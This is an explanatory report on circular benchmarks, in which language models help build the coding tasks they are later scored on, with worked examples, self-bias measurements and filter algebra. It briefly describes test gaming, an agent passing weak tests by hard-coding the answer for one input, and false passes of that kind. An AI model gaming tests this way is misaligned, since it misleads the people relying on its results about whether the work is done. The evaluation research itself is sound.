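# Circular benchmarks: what happens when a model helps build the coding tasks it is tested on

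## What makes a benchmark circular?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers give to different AI systems to compare them. Most of these systems are now coding agents, which are large language models that open files, run commands and edit code in a loop before submitting a change. An agent's solve rate is the share of tasks on which its submission passes the tests, and people commonly treat it as a measure of how well the underlying model can program. The best-known family of these benchmarks began with *SWE-bench* (2023), which takes its tasks from real bug reports and feature requests on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Later members include SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

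People built the early benchmarks with scripts and a lot of manual work. Builders now give much of that work to language models, which pick tasks, rewrite descriptions, write tests and check the result. Sometimes the benchmark's leaderboard also includes one of those models. The benchmark is then circular, because the model's score partly reflects choices it made while helping to build the benchmark.

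### One task, taken apart

In an invented example, a small Python library converts written durations into seconds. A user opens an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request, because `parse_duration("1h 30m")` returns 3,600, silently ignoring everything after the space. A maintainer submits a fix as a pull request, a proposed code change that others can review and merge into the project. The fix handles the space and also makes the function raise a new error, `DurationError`, on text it cannot read. The pull request includes two new tests. A benchmark builder can turn the issue, the fix and the tests into a task.

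| Part of the task | In the example | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | The library's code just before the fix | Yes |
| Description | The text of the issue | Yes |
| Reference solution (gold patch) | The maintainer's fix, about ten changed lines | No |
| Fail-to-pass tests | One expects 5,400 for "1h 30m"; the other expects `DurationError` for "1h 30x" | No |
| Pass-to-pass tests | Forty older tests, such as "90m" giving 5,400 | The tests are in the repository, but the agent does not get the list |

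SWE-bench Verified has the same structure, as Brand and Denain describe in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025). *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) uses R for the repository before the fix and X* for the reference solution. A fail-to-pass test fails on R and passes on R with X* applied. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) gives the usual scoring rule, which counts a task as resolved only if the agent's patch applies cleanly, every fail-to-pass test passes and no pass-to-pass test breaks.

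The second of the two new tests requires `DurationError`, which the issue never mentions, so an agent that repairs the bug but raises Python's ordinary `ValueError` fails the task. This is a false rejection, where the tests reject a correct solution. Real tasks have the same flaw. *SWE-Factory* (2025) shows one from the attrs library in which the reference solution adds a function called `to_bool` and the test imports that exact name. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute the problem to taking both sets of tests from the original pull request, so that one person's solution defines what counts as correct. The opposite error is a false pass, where the tests accept a wrong solution, such as one that passes the first test by hard-coding the answer for "1h 30m".

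### How a pull request becomes a task

*SWE-bench* started from about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. It then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the candidates with at least one test that failed before and passed after, which left 2,294 tasks. The duration task was selected by these mechanical rules, with no language model involved.

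A model can influence a benchmark even at this first stage, sourcing. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called Harvest, built from requests that developers at Meta had typed to an AI coding assistant. It uses only sessions that led to a merged code change. Requests that the assistant couldn't handle would seldom have led to a merge, so the pool probably leans towards work that the assistant's model could do.

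Next, someone has to get an old version of the library running with the right dependencies so that the tests can run. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) gave this job to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The model picks out files such as the README, writes up to three installation recipes, and uses the error log to revise a recipe that fails. It produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. If the model cannot install the duration library, the task is dropped, even if the bug would make a good test. The number of tasks kept also depends on which model is used. The pipeline in *SWE-Factory* kept 329 tasks with a DeepSeek model, 381 with a GPT model and 320 with a Gemini model.

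Builders then filter the candidates that run. They aim to remove tasks that no test can check, trivial tasks, and tests unrelated to the change. A judgement filter relies on a model's opinion. For Harvest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads up to 4,000 characters of each request and assigns it to one of seventeen types, some of which the builders had marked in advance as untestable. It also reads the candidate tests and discards those with no link to the changed code.

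In an outcome filter, a model attempts the task, and its success or failure decides whether the task stays. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) prompted a model to write each patch without the issue text and used the results to remove 128 tasks as contaminated. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) filters in the opposite direction, keeping only the review comments that a coding agent can resolve. A model can also make choices that are easier to overlook. In *FeatureBench* (2026), one step in extracting the patch has a model sort the objects that a test file imports into those under test and helpers.

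The next step is to word the task. *CORE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for code search, uses one prompt to turn issue and pull-request text into queries like those a developer would type, and another to remove queries that leak the answer or contain almost no information, such as a bare "Fix issue #2216". *CodeTaste* (2026) starts from past refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, and translates each one into a task description. In the duration task, agents that would otherwise raise a different error will fail unless the rewritten description mentions `DurationError`.

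Tests usually come with the pull request. When they do not, the benchmark's builder has to produce them. The pipeline in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, for example, converts reviewers' plain-language comments into executable tests. Whoever writes tests for the duration library affects which solutions pass by deciding whether the library must also accept two spaces in a row, a comma, or "1 hour 30 minutes".

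The last step is to audit the tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, three people independently assessed each candidate task. Badertdinov and colleagues had 21,336 tasks, too many to assess that way, so they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on those human assessments to predict whether an issue was clear, how hard the task was and whether the tests were sound. On 413 validation examples, its predictions of clarity were correct 79% of the time, about the same as if it had always chosen the more common label. Badertdinov and colleagues publish the predicted labels with the tasks so that users can filter by them.

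A human audit can also depend on models. Brand and Denain looked for faulty tasks among the 85 SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of the five top submissions had solved. They read 40 and judged 14 invalid. People judged the tasks, but the models' failures determined which tasks they considered, so this kind of audit will miss a faulty test that the leading models happen to pass.

### Why builders hand the work to models

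Builders use models largely because making a benchmark by hand takes so much labour. OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen SWE-bench tasks for a verified set of 500, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). Builders must also process far more candidates than they keep. The benchmark in *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* began with more than 2,000 candidates and finished with 163. It isn't feasible to build a collection on the scale of SWE-rebench, which draws on 3,468 repositories, by hand.

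The work also has to be repeated. Public tasks end up in training data, and strong models soon solve most of an older benchmark, so builders want a steady supply of new tasks. Jha and colleagues have a further reason to rebuild Harvest periodically, because command-line tools and compilers in Meta's single huge repository expire after 30 to 365 days, and a frozen benchmark then stops running. They consider human checking infeasible at that pace. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that as models improve, people may struggle to write questions that are hard enough.

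### A definition

A builder model is one that helped select, write, test or audit a benchmark's tasks, and an evaluated model is one with a reported score on the benchmark. A benchmark is circular with respect to a model when that model has both roles and its behaviour as a builder affected which tasks the benchmark includes, what their descriptions contain, or which tests determine the outcome.

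Let B(M) be the benchmark produced when model M does the builder's work, and S(N, B(M)) be model N's score on it. A fair comparison varies N and holds the benchmark fixed. In S(M, B(M)), M is tested on a benchmark it helped build, so its quirks can shape both the questions and the answers. A practical way to check for this is to replace M with another model during construction, keep everything else the same, and see whether the tasks, wordings or tests change. The three totals from SWE-Factory suggest that they often will.

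Whether a benchmark is circular depends on which model is being tested. Harvest is circular for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which filtered its tasks and is also one of the five models that Jha and colleagues scored. It is not circular in the same direct way for GPT-5.4, which was tested on the same tasks. Jha and colleagues do not address Claude's two roles in their discussion of threats to validity.

A benchmark can meet this definition even if the circularity barely changes its scores. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the installation recipes for SWE-rebench and then appeared on its leaderboard, where it resolved 9.3% of the tasks from March and April 2025, compared with 26.7% for GPT-4.1. The benchmark did depend on Qwen, but skill at installing a library is only loosely related to skill at fixing its bugs, so it is hard to see how writing the recipes could have helped Qwen much.

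### Which way the bias runs, and how far it spreads

Any bias can favour the builder model or count against it. Yuan and colleagues use the term "self-bias" for a model's advantage over other models on material it produced itself. They distinguish three causes: the model may choose subjects it is good at, phrase questions in a style it handles well, or put a mistake in the answer key that it later repeats. The third applies easily to code. Suppose a model takes "1h 30" to mean one hour and thirty seconds, and writes a test to match. When it later attempts the task, it will probably read the text the same way and pass, while an agent that assumes thirty minutes fails.

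Filters can also put the model that helped build a benchmark at a disadvantage. If a builder drops every task that model M solved, M loses all of its successes, whereas a rival loses only the ones it shares with M. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, saw this pattern in an earlier generation of language models, on reading and reasoning questions. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter out easy examples. Nearly every model fell in the ranking, most by several places, when the filter and the model shared the same pretrained base.

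Because of that shared base, the problem extends beyond the builder model to its model family, the models from one developer that share training data, methods or a base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when the two models came from the same developer, and nearly 7 points higher on a second leaderboard with 349 models. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. These figures may not transfer to coding tasks, but they suggest that a builder model shares some of its mistakes with its family and some with models from other developers. Harvest's scoreboard includes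 three models from the builder's family, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A benchmark's rankings are more sensitive to the choice of tasks than its average score is. Harvest has 132 tasks, so each is worth about 0.76 percentage points of solve rate, and Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished within roughly one point of each other. Replacing two tasks that only GPT-5.4 can solve with two that only Opus 4.6 can solve would lower GPT-5.4's score by 1.5 points and raise Opus 4.6's by the same amount, leaving the average over all five models unchanged. Jha and colleagues warn against ranking the top three, as leaderboards still do, because the variation between runs is as large as the gaps between the models.

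### What circularity is not

Writers on benchmarks use the word "circular" inconsistently. *RigorBench* (2026) applies it to a language model that grades other models' work, and also to researchers who test a tool they developed themselves. Both are fair concerns, but they can arise even when the model being tested did not help build the tasks.

Contamination means that a model was trained on the test tasks or their solutions. It can affect a model that had no part in building the benchmark, and a new benchmark can be free of it and still be circular. Contamination and circularity do interact, however, because the SWE-Cycle filter that removes contaminated tasks is itself an outcome filter.

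Judge bias occurs when a model that marks the answers favours its own. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated this bias from the effect of writing the benchmark, in a study of machine translation. Each of three models ranked itself first on a benchmark that it had both written and marked. When the answers were scored with an independent metric instead, a smaller advantage remained.

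Test gaming occurs when an agent solving a task exploits weak tests with a narrow workaround, such as hard-coding the answer for "1h 30m". This can happen whether a person or a model wrote the tests.

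## How is the bias measured, and how large is it?

Suppose model A writes the descriptions for a benchmark and then solves 62% of its tasks. The score could be high because A's own wording is easy for it to follow, because A is good at programming, or because the descriptions are clear enough to help every model. The score alone doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

Comparing two scores can rule out model strength or task difficulty as the explanation, but not both. If model A beats model B on tasks A helped build, A may just be the stronger model. If A does better on its own tasks than on B's, its tasks may just be easier. A similar problem comes up when models mark answers. In *League of LLMs* (2025), three OpenAI models gave answers from their own family an average of 79.94 and answers from other families 70.94. The nine-point gap may be favouritism, but OpenAI's models may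 also have given better answers, and the study allows for both explanations.

### Every builder against every evaluated model

Researchers can separate these explanations by having several models each build a set of tasks and then running every model on every set. For example, models A and B could each describe a random half of the same pool of pull requests, then both attempt all the tasks.

| Evaluated model | Tasks A described | Tasks B described |
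|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 55% |
| B | 54% | 57% |

A scores 62 on its own tasks and 55 on B's, a difference of 7 points. If A's descriptions were simply clearer, B should also do better on A's tasks, but it scores 54 on them and 57 on its own. Subtracting B's difference from A's gives (62 − 55) − (54 − 57) = 10 points. Statisticians call this an interaction, because it depends on the pairing of builder and evaluated model. The 10 points are the sum of A's 7-point gain and B's 3-point gain on their own tasks, so the average gain is 5 points.

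A little algebra shows why this works. Treat each score as the sum of the evaluated model's ability, the easiness of the builder's tasks, and a gain g when a model attempts its own tasks. Let d be how much easier A's tasks are than B's. Subtracting A's score on B's tasks from its score on A's tasks cancels A's ability and leaves d + g(A) = 7. The same subtraction for B's scores gives d − g(B) = −3. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes d and gives g(A) + g(B) = 10.

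The equations determine the total gain but not how it is split between the two models. If A's descriptions are 7 points easier for every model, A gains nothing and B gains 10. If they are 3 points harder, A gains 10 and B gains nothing. Scores from a held-out model, one that played no part in building the tasks, can determine the split. If model C scores 50% on A's tasks and 48% on B's, then d is 2 and each builder gains 5 points. But C has to be unrelated to both builders. A model from A's family would probably share some of A's gain, which would make A's tasks look easier than they are and A's gain look smaller.

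Percentage points can also mislead when scores are close to 100%. Suppose A is the stronger model and writes the harder tasks. A scores 70% on its own tasks and 95% on B's, while B scores 50% on A's tasks and 90% on its own. The interaction is (70 − 95) − (50 − 90) = 15 points, but this can happen even if neither model has an advantage on its own tasks, because B's tasks are so easy that A can't outscore B by much on them. A common correction converts each solve rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The interaction is then only 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the first example.

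The interaction measures the effect of only the steps the builders controlled. A and B received pull requests at random and wrote only the descriptions, so the 5 points come from wording. If they had also chosen the pull requests and written the tests, the same table would show the combined effect of selection, wording and tests.

### Mathematics and language understanding

Yuan and colleagues made one of the most detailed measurements. They had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and QwQ-32B, each write one benchmark in mathematics and one in language understanding. Each model wrote both the questions and the answer key, using a procedure called BenchMaker. All seven then took all the benchmarks.

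To allow for differences in difficulty, Yuan and colleagues compare a model's accuracy with that of K reference models on the same benchmark:

relative score of M = K × accuracy of M ÷ sum of the K reference models' accuracies

A model's relative score on a benchmark is its score divided by the average score of the reference models, so a model that matches that average gets 1. Self-bias is the model's relative score on the benchmark it wrote minus its relative score on a benchmark that people wrote. The human-written benchmarks were MATH for mathematics and MMLU-Pro for language understanding. For example, if a model scores 66% on its own benchmark and the reference models average 60%, its relative score is 1.10. If its relative score on MATH is 1, its self-bias is 0.10.

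The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a benchmark where the reference models average 60%, those biases would amount to about 6 and 3.5 percentage points, more than enough to reorder the top three models on Harvest.

The size of the effect also depends on how the benchmark is built. In later runs, Yuan and colleagues drew builders and reference models at random from a larger pool and added a third subject, commonsense reasoning. BenchMaker then gave self-biases of 0.121, 0.080 and 0.110 in the three subjects. AttrPrompt, a simpler method in which the model writes questions to fit randomly chosen topics and other attributes, gave 0.143, 0.115 and 0.109. The generated benchmarks were fairly poor substitutes for the human ones. The correlation between the reference models' results on generated and human benchmarks averaged 0.655 across both methods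 and all three subjects.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to split self-bias into three parts. In each experiment, they started from the human benchmark and let the builder supply one thing.

| Part | What the builder supplies | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | An answer key for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question domain | Questions, which another party rewords and answers | 0.025 | 0.008 |
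| Style | New wording for human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Sum of the parts | | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Self-bias measured directly | Everything | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The three parts add up to more than the self-bias measured directly, by about a third in mathematics and a fifth in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong labels, but those are shares of the sum. As shares of the directly measured self-bias, they would be 89% and 95%. The parts probably overlap. For example, a model writing its own questions may stick to ones it can answer, and so make fewer mistakes in the answer key than it would on MATH. The order of the three parts is the same in both subjects and is more trustworthy than the percentages.

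Wrong labels matter so much because a model tends to repeat its own answers. Suppose that on one question, model 1 answers X 80% of the time and Y 20% of the time, while model 2 answers X 30% of the time and Y 70%. If model 1 writes the answer key and later takes the test, it matches its own key with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Model 2 matches its own key with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Either model matches the other's key with probability only 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. Yuan and colleagues prove that, averaged over any group of models, a model agrees with its own key at least as often as with keys from the whole group. The proof doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it holds even when every key is wrong.

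If hidden tests work like an answer key, letting a model write them should be riskier than letting it reword descriptions. This is an extrapolation, because Yuan and colleagues ran no coding tasks.

Their decomposition also has a weak point. Hiring people to annotate every combination was impractical, so OpenAI's o3-mini did it instead. In the question-domain experiment, o3-mini reworded the questions and supplied the answers. The supposedly neutral version therefore contains o3-mini's style and mistakes, and two of the seven builders, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are also OpenAI models.

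The human benchmarks are an imperfect baseline too. Yuan and colleagues used a statistical test and found signs of contamination in two of the seven models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. A model that has trained on MATH questions will score too high on MATH, and subtracting that score makes its self-bias look too small. The other models' relative scores on MATH are then too low, so their self-bias looks too large.

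### Translation

Xu and colleagues compare how models rank one another, without a human baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for every language pair. All three models translated every text, and each model then scored all the translations of the texts it had written. The main results cover translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish.

Xu and colleagues turned the scores on each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and defined the bias of a model M as:

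bias of M = average rank of M on its own benchmark − average rank of M on the other models' benchmarks

A negative number means that M ranks itself higher than its peers rank it. Using ranks removes differences in difficulty, because the three models are compared on the same texts. The ranks below are averaged over the four languages.

| Ranked model | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
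|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Claude Opus 4 ranked first on its own benchmark and last on both of the others. Its bias was 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) / 2 = −0.550, compared with −0.261 for Gemini and −0.294 for GPT-4.1.

These numbers combine the effects of writing the texts and judging the translations. With the independent metric, MetricX-QE, as the judge instead, the bias shrank to −0.124 for Gemini, −0.239 for GPT-4.1 and −0.093 for Claude. So most of Claude's advantage came from judging, while most of GPT-4.1's remained. Coding benchmarks don't usually use a model as judge, so these smaller figures are more comparable to them.

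The effects of writing and judging don't simply add up. GPT-4.1's bias was −0.443 when the models judged translations of texts that people had written, larger than its −0.294 for writing and judging together. The two figures come from different texts, and Xu and colleagues warn against comparing them directly.

Kurdish was an exception, with a Gemini bias of 0.005, effectively zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that models have more training data in Kurdish than in Bemba, Aymara or Luo, and so write Kurdish texts that are more varied and have fewer model-specific patterns. GPT-4.1 and Claude also showed their smallest biases on Kurdish, at −0.150 and −0.425, although Claude's was still large.

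Other results fit this explanation. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts broke down into heavy repetition, and Gemini was generally better than the other models at turning its own broken texts into clean English. When the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, no model's bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction. But fluency doesn't explain everything. When Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with chatbot prompts, Gemini's bias shrank from −0.385 in Bemba to −0.018 in English, but GPT-4.1's stayed at about −0.2 in both. If the explanation carries over to code, the bias from a builder model should be smaller for tasks in Python than for tasks in a language that was rare in its training data.

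The average of the other models' rankings is a stand-in for true quality, and it can be wrong. Suppose three models are equally good, and every benchmark ranks its builder first and ties the other two. A fair ranking would give each model an average rank of 2. Each gets 1 on its own benchmark and 2.5 on the others, so the formula gives −1.5, even though each model's own benchmark raised it by only one place. The extra half-place arises because the peers' benchmarks favor their own builders, which lowers the model from 2 to 2.5. Peers can also make the same mistake, in which case the ranking that differs from theirs may be the right one. Xu and colleagues accept that they measure self-preference relative to peers, not relative to true quality. The independent metric doesn't fully solve this, because the peers still wrote the texts used for comparison.

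### Studies that found small or mixed effects

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) has models generate problems about finding the anomaly in a text, then compares models from the generator's family with all the others on the same benchmark. The difference was close to zero for all four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA), and no family came top on its own benchmark. This comparison doesn't correct for ability, so a weak family could have a real advantage and still show no difference. But the four families can't all be weaker than the rest, so together the results are fairly good evidence against a general family advantage on these problems.

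*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's scores on questions written by its own family with its scores on questions written by other families. In most of the paper's nine question sets, six models wrote questions on subjects including computer science, mathematics and medicine, and ten models answered them. The paper describes the family effects as "typically modest" overall, with exceptions for particular families and subjects. Its method corrects for the ability of the models but not for the difficulty of the questions, so a family that writes hard questions will appear to do badly on them even if it outscores every other family.

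The same caution applies to *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), whose tasks require an agent to use external tools such as databases and web services. Seventeen of the 24 evaluated models belong to families that also wrote tasks, and on average these models scored 0.5 points higher on their own family's tasks than on the rest. But six of the seventeen are Qwen models, and giving each of the ten families equal weight raises the average difference to about 2 points, which is still well within the noise.

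Individual results ranged from −19.0 to +28.2 points. GLM-5.1, for example, solved 71.9% of the tasks from its own family and 46.4% of the others. Without a correction for difficulty, it is unclear whether GLM-5.1 had an advantage or its family wrote easy tasks. When Kamiński and colleagues recalculated the leaderboard without each model's own-family tasks, GLM-5.1 dropped from second place to third, and the rest of the order hardly changed.

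A large enough table of results makes it possible to estimate separately a model's advantage on its own material and its advantage on material from other models in its family. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates both for models used as judges. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. There seems to be no equivalent estimate for models that help build the tasks.

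### Security exercises in EvoProbe

*EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks closer to the work of coding agents. In the first round, eight models each contributed six hacking exercises, one in each of six categories such as web security, reverse engineering and cryptography. The same models then each attempted all 48 exercises three times, using a command line in an isolated environment. A script scored each attempt from 0 to 10 according to the subtasks completed.

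Guo and colleagues don't report an own-task advantage, but they publish the averages needed to calculate one. For each builder, they give the average score of all eight models on its tasks and the average for the other seven. The builder's own score is eight times the first average minus seven times the second. For GPT-5.6-Terra, this is 8 × 3.50 − 7 × 3.23 = 5.39.

The eight models score an average of about 6.5 out of ten on tasks they built themselves and about 5.8 on tasks the other models built. Every model built one set of tasks and attempted all eight sets, so differences in ability and difficulty cancel out of this comparison. On average, a model gains about 0.75 points on its own tasks.

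Without the correction for difficulty, GPT-5.6-Terra would appear to lose 2.7 points on its own tasks, because it averaged 5.39 on them and 8.08 on everyone else's. Its tasks were the hardest in the set, and the other seven models averaged only 3.23 on them. With the correction, GPT-5.6-Terra neither gained nor lost. Most of the average gain comes from GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5, which gained roughly 2 points each.

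With only six tasks per builder, the estimated gain of 0.75 points could still be due to chance. If scores vary by about 3 points from task to task after allowing for ability and difficulty, the standard error of the average gain (the typical error from using a limited sample of tasks) is nearly half a point. The estimated gain is then less than two standard errors from zero, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

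The published figures also allow a test for a family effect, because three of the eight models come from OpenAI.

| Evaluated models | 18 tasks from OpenAI's models | 30 tasks from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Three OpenAI models | 5.33 | 8.15 |
| Five other models | 3.32 | 6.22 |

The interaction is (5.33 − 8.15) − (3.32 − 6.22) = 0.08, which is close to zero. OpenAI's models have less room to pull ahead on the easier tasks, but this limit can't be hiding an advantage for the family, because it would push the interaction up, as in the invented example with scores of 95% and 90%.

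EvoProbe also filters tasks by outcome. Guo and colleagues had a ninth model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, attempt the candidate tasks and dropped those on which it got full marks. The scoreboard doesn't include that model, but it does include two close relatives, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, which appears to be a later version of Flash-Preview, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview. The filter may have affected their scores.

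No one seems to have published a comparable table for repository-level coding tasks, such as those in SWE-bench, in which an agent changes an existing codebase. For now, the size of the effect on these tasks has to be estimated largely from other benchmarks. EvoProbe is probably the closest match, since its agents work at a command line and scripts check the results.

### How many tasks a measurement needs

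Building such a table takes a lot of tasks. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its solve rate is √(p(1 − p) / n). With 132 tasks, the size of Harvest, and a solve rate of 50%, that is √(0.25 / 132), or about 4.4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about 8.5 points either way. Running the agent again on the same tasks reduces the part of this error that comes from the agent's own randomness, but not the part that comes from which tasks are in the benchmark.

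An estimate of own-task gain combines four such scores. If they were independent, the average gain in a two-builder table with 132 tasks per builder would also have a standard error of 4.4 points. But both models attempt the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so some of the noise cancels. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the standard error falls to about 3.1 points. The 5-point gain in the invented example would then be only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so chance could easily have produced it.

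The next table shows roughly how many tasks each builder would need to supply for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes two builders, solve rates near 50% and the same correlation of 0.5.

| True average gain on own tasks | Tasks needed from each builder |
|---|---|
| 10 points | About 100 |
| 5 points | About 390 |
| 2 points | About 2,450 |

More builders would improve the estimate of the average gain, because each adds another own-task score, but would do much less for the estimate of any one model's gain. In the DynamicMCPBench results, the published percentages imply that Claude Haiku 4.5's family wrote about 30 of the 750 tasks and MiniMax-M3's about 25. Their deficits of 18.5 and 19.0 points are based on seven and six solved tasks, respectively. GLM-5.1's family wrote about 114 tasks, and its 25.5-point lead is more than five standard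 errors from zero. That lead is unlikely to be due to chance, although easy tasks could still explain it.

Xu and colleagues got clear results from 200 texts per language because the effects were large and every text produced a ranking, which carries more information than a pass or fail. When they resampled the Bemba texts 10,000 times, each model still ranked clearly better on its own benchmark than the other models did, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual texts. The experiment included only three models, so it can't show how others would behave.

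A benchmark can therefore show no significant self-bias and still have a bias large enough to matter. With 132 tasks per builder and a standard error of 3.1 points, an estimated gain of zero is consistent with a true gain of up to about 6 points, far more than the gaps between the top three models on Harvest.

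## How does filtering by a model's successes and failures change its score?

An outcome filter selects benchmark tasks by whether a model solved them. A failure filter keeps only the tasks the model failed, to make the benchmark hard, and this lowers that model's later score. A success filter keeps only the tasks the model solved, to show that they are solvable, and this raises its score. Other models that struggle with the same tasks shift in the same direction, but by less. Simple algebra gives the direction of the bias in advance, but measuring a bias of a few points takes hundreds of tasks.

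### A worked example

Suppose models A and B are equally good at programming and there is a pool of 300 tasks. An agent's results are partly random, so each model has some chance of solving a given task. A has a 10% chance on each of the first hundred tasks, 50% on the second hundred and 90% on the third. B's chances vary just as much from task to task, but somewhat different tasks are hard for B, so its chances average 30%, 50% and 70% on the same three groups. Both models average 50% on the full pool.

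A now attempts every task once, and the builder keeps only the tasks A fails. Then both models take the finished benchmark.

| A's chance of solving the task | Tasks in the pool | Tasks A fails, which stay | A solves on a fresh run | B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 9 | 27 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 300 | 150 | 43 (28.7%) | 59 (39.3%) |

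B leads by 10.7 points, although the two models are equally good. Even if B were uniformly 10 points weaker than A, it would still score slightly higher.

If the builder keeps the tasks A solves instead, the three groups contribute 10, 50 and 90 tasks. A then scores 71.3% on a fresh run and B scores 60.7%, so A now leads by the same 10.7 points.

### The general formula

Let p_A and p_B be the two models' chances of solving a task, and let m_A and m_B be the averages of those chances over the pool. A failure filter keeps each task with probability 1 − p_A, so A's expected score on a fresh run is the average of p_A(1 − p_A) divided by the average of 1 − p_A. The average of p_A² equals m_A² plus the variance of p_A, which measures how much A's chances differ from task to task. Substituting that gives:

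A's score after a failure filter = m_A − Var(p_A) / (1 − m_A)

The same steps for B replace the variance with the covariance, which measures how far B's chances rise and fall with A's:

B's score after a failure filter = m_B − Cov(p_A, p_B) / (1 − m_A)

A success filter keeps each task with probability p_A, which turns the subtraction into an addition and changes the divisor:

A's score after a success filter = m_A + Var(p_A) / m_A

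B's score after a success filter = m_B + Cov(p_A, p_B) / m_A

In the example, the variance is (0.4² + 0² + 0.4²) / 3 = 0.107 and the covariance is half that. These values reproduce the four percentages.

Real agents fall somewhere between two extremes. If A has the same chance of solving every task, the variance in the formulas is zero, A's failures are pure luck, and filtering on them doesn't bias its score. If A always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, it scores 0% after a failure filter and 100% after a success filter, however many times it runs.

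### Why a fresh run doesn't fix it

A scores 0% on the run used for a failure filter, because the builder kept only the tasks A failed. Running A again and reporting the new result only partly corrects this. In the example, A's score rises to 28.7%, because A solves some of the tasks it had failed through bad luck. Further runs will also average 28.7%, because rerunning A doesn't change the mix of tasks. Tasks that A has a 10% chance of solving made up a third of the pool but make up 60% of the benchmark.

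Running A more often before filtering can widen the gap between A and B, because the extra attempts identify A's real weaknesses more accurately. If the builder gives A four attempts at each task and keeps only the tasks A fails every time, A later scores 13.5% and B scores 31.7%, a gap of 18 points.

Models related to A are penalized too, because their chances of solving a task rise and fall with A's. The next table adds two models to the example, each with an average chance of 50% and the same spread as A.

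| Evaluated model | Correlation with A | Score after a failure filter | Score after a success filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A itself | 1 | 28.7% | 71.3% |
| A close relative | 0.9 | 30.8% | 69.2% |
| B | 0.5 | 39.3% | 60.7% |
| A model with unrelated strengths | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Leaving A off the leaderboard therefore helps little if A's successor is on it. In EvoProbe, for example, the formula suggests that filtering with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview lowered the scores of its two relatives compared with those of the other models, though by an unknown amount.

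### The 2021 experiment with 18 models

Phang and colleagues ran the early controlled test of this effect. They worked with four sets of questions. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Each model's turn as the filter followed an adapted version of a procedure called AFLite:

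1. Train the filtering model briefly on part of the training data: 10% of it for MNLI and SNLI, and 5,000 examples for the other two.
2. Use that model to turn every question into a list of numbers.
3. Train many simple classifiers on those numbers, each with a different random part of the training data, and have them all predict the answers to the test questions.
4. Drop every test question that a set share of the classifiers gets right.
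5. Drop the most predictable training examples too, and repeat until a round removes too few of them to be worth continuing.

Phang and colleagues trained the evaluated models separately from the filter, on the full training data. The filter and an evaluated model could therefore share a pretrained base, but the filter never used that model's answers. Any extra penalty for a shared base is a family effect, like the one for A's close relative in the table.

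That penalty pushed most models down the ranking when they shared a base model with the filter. None rose, and the weakest could not fall because it was already last.

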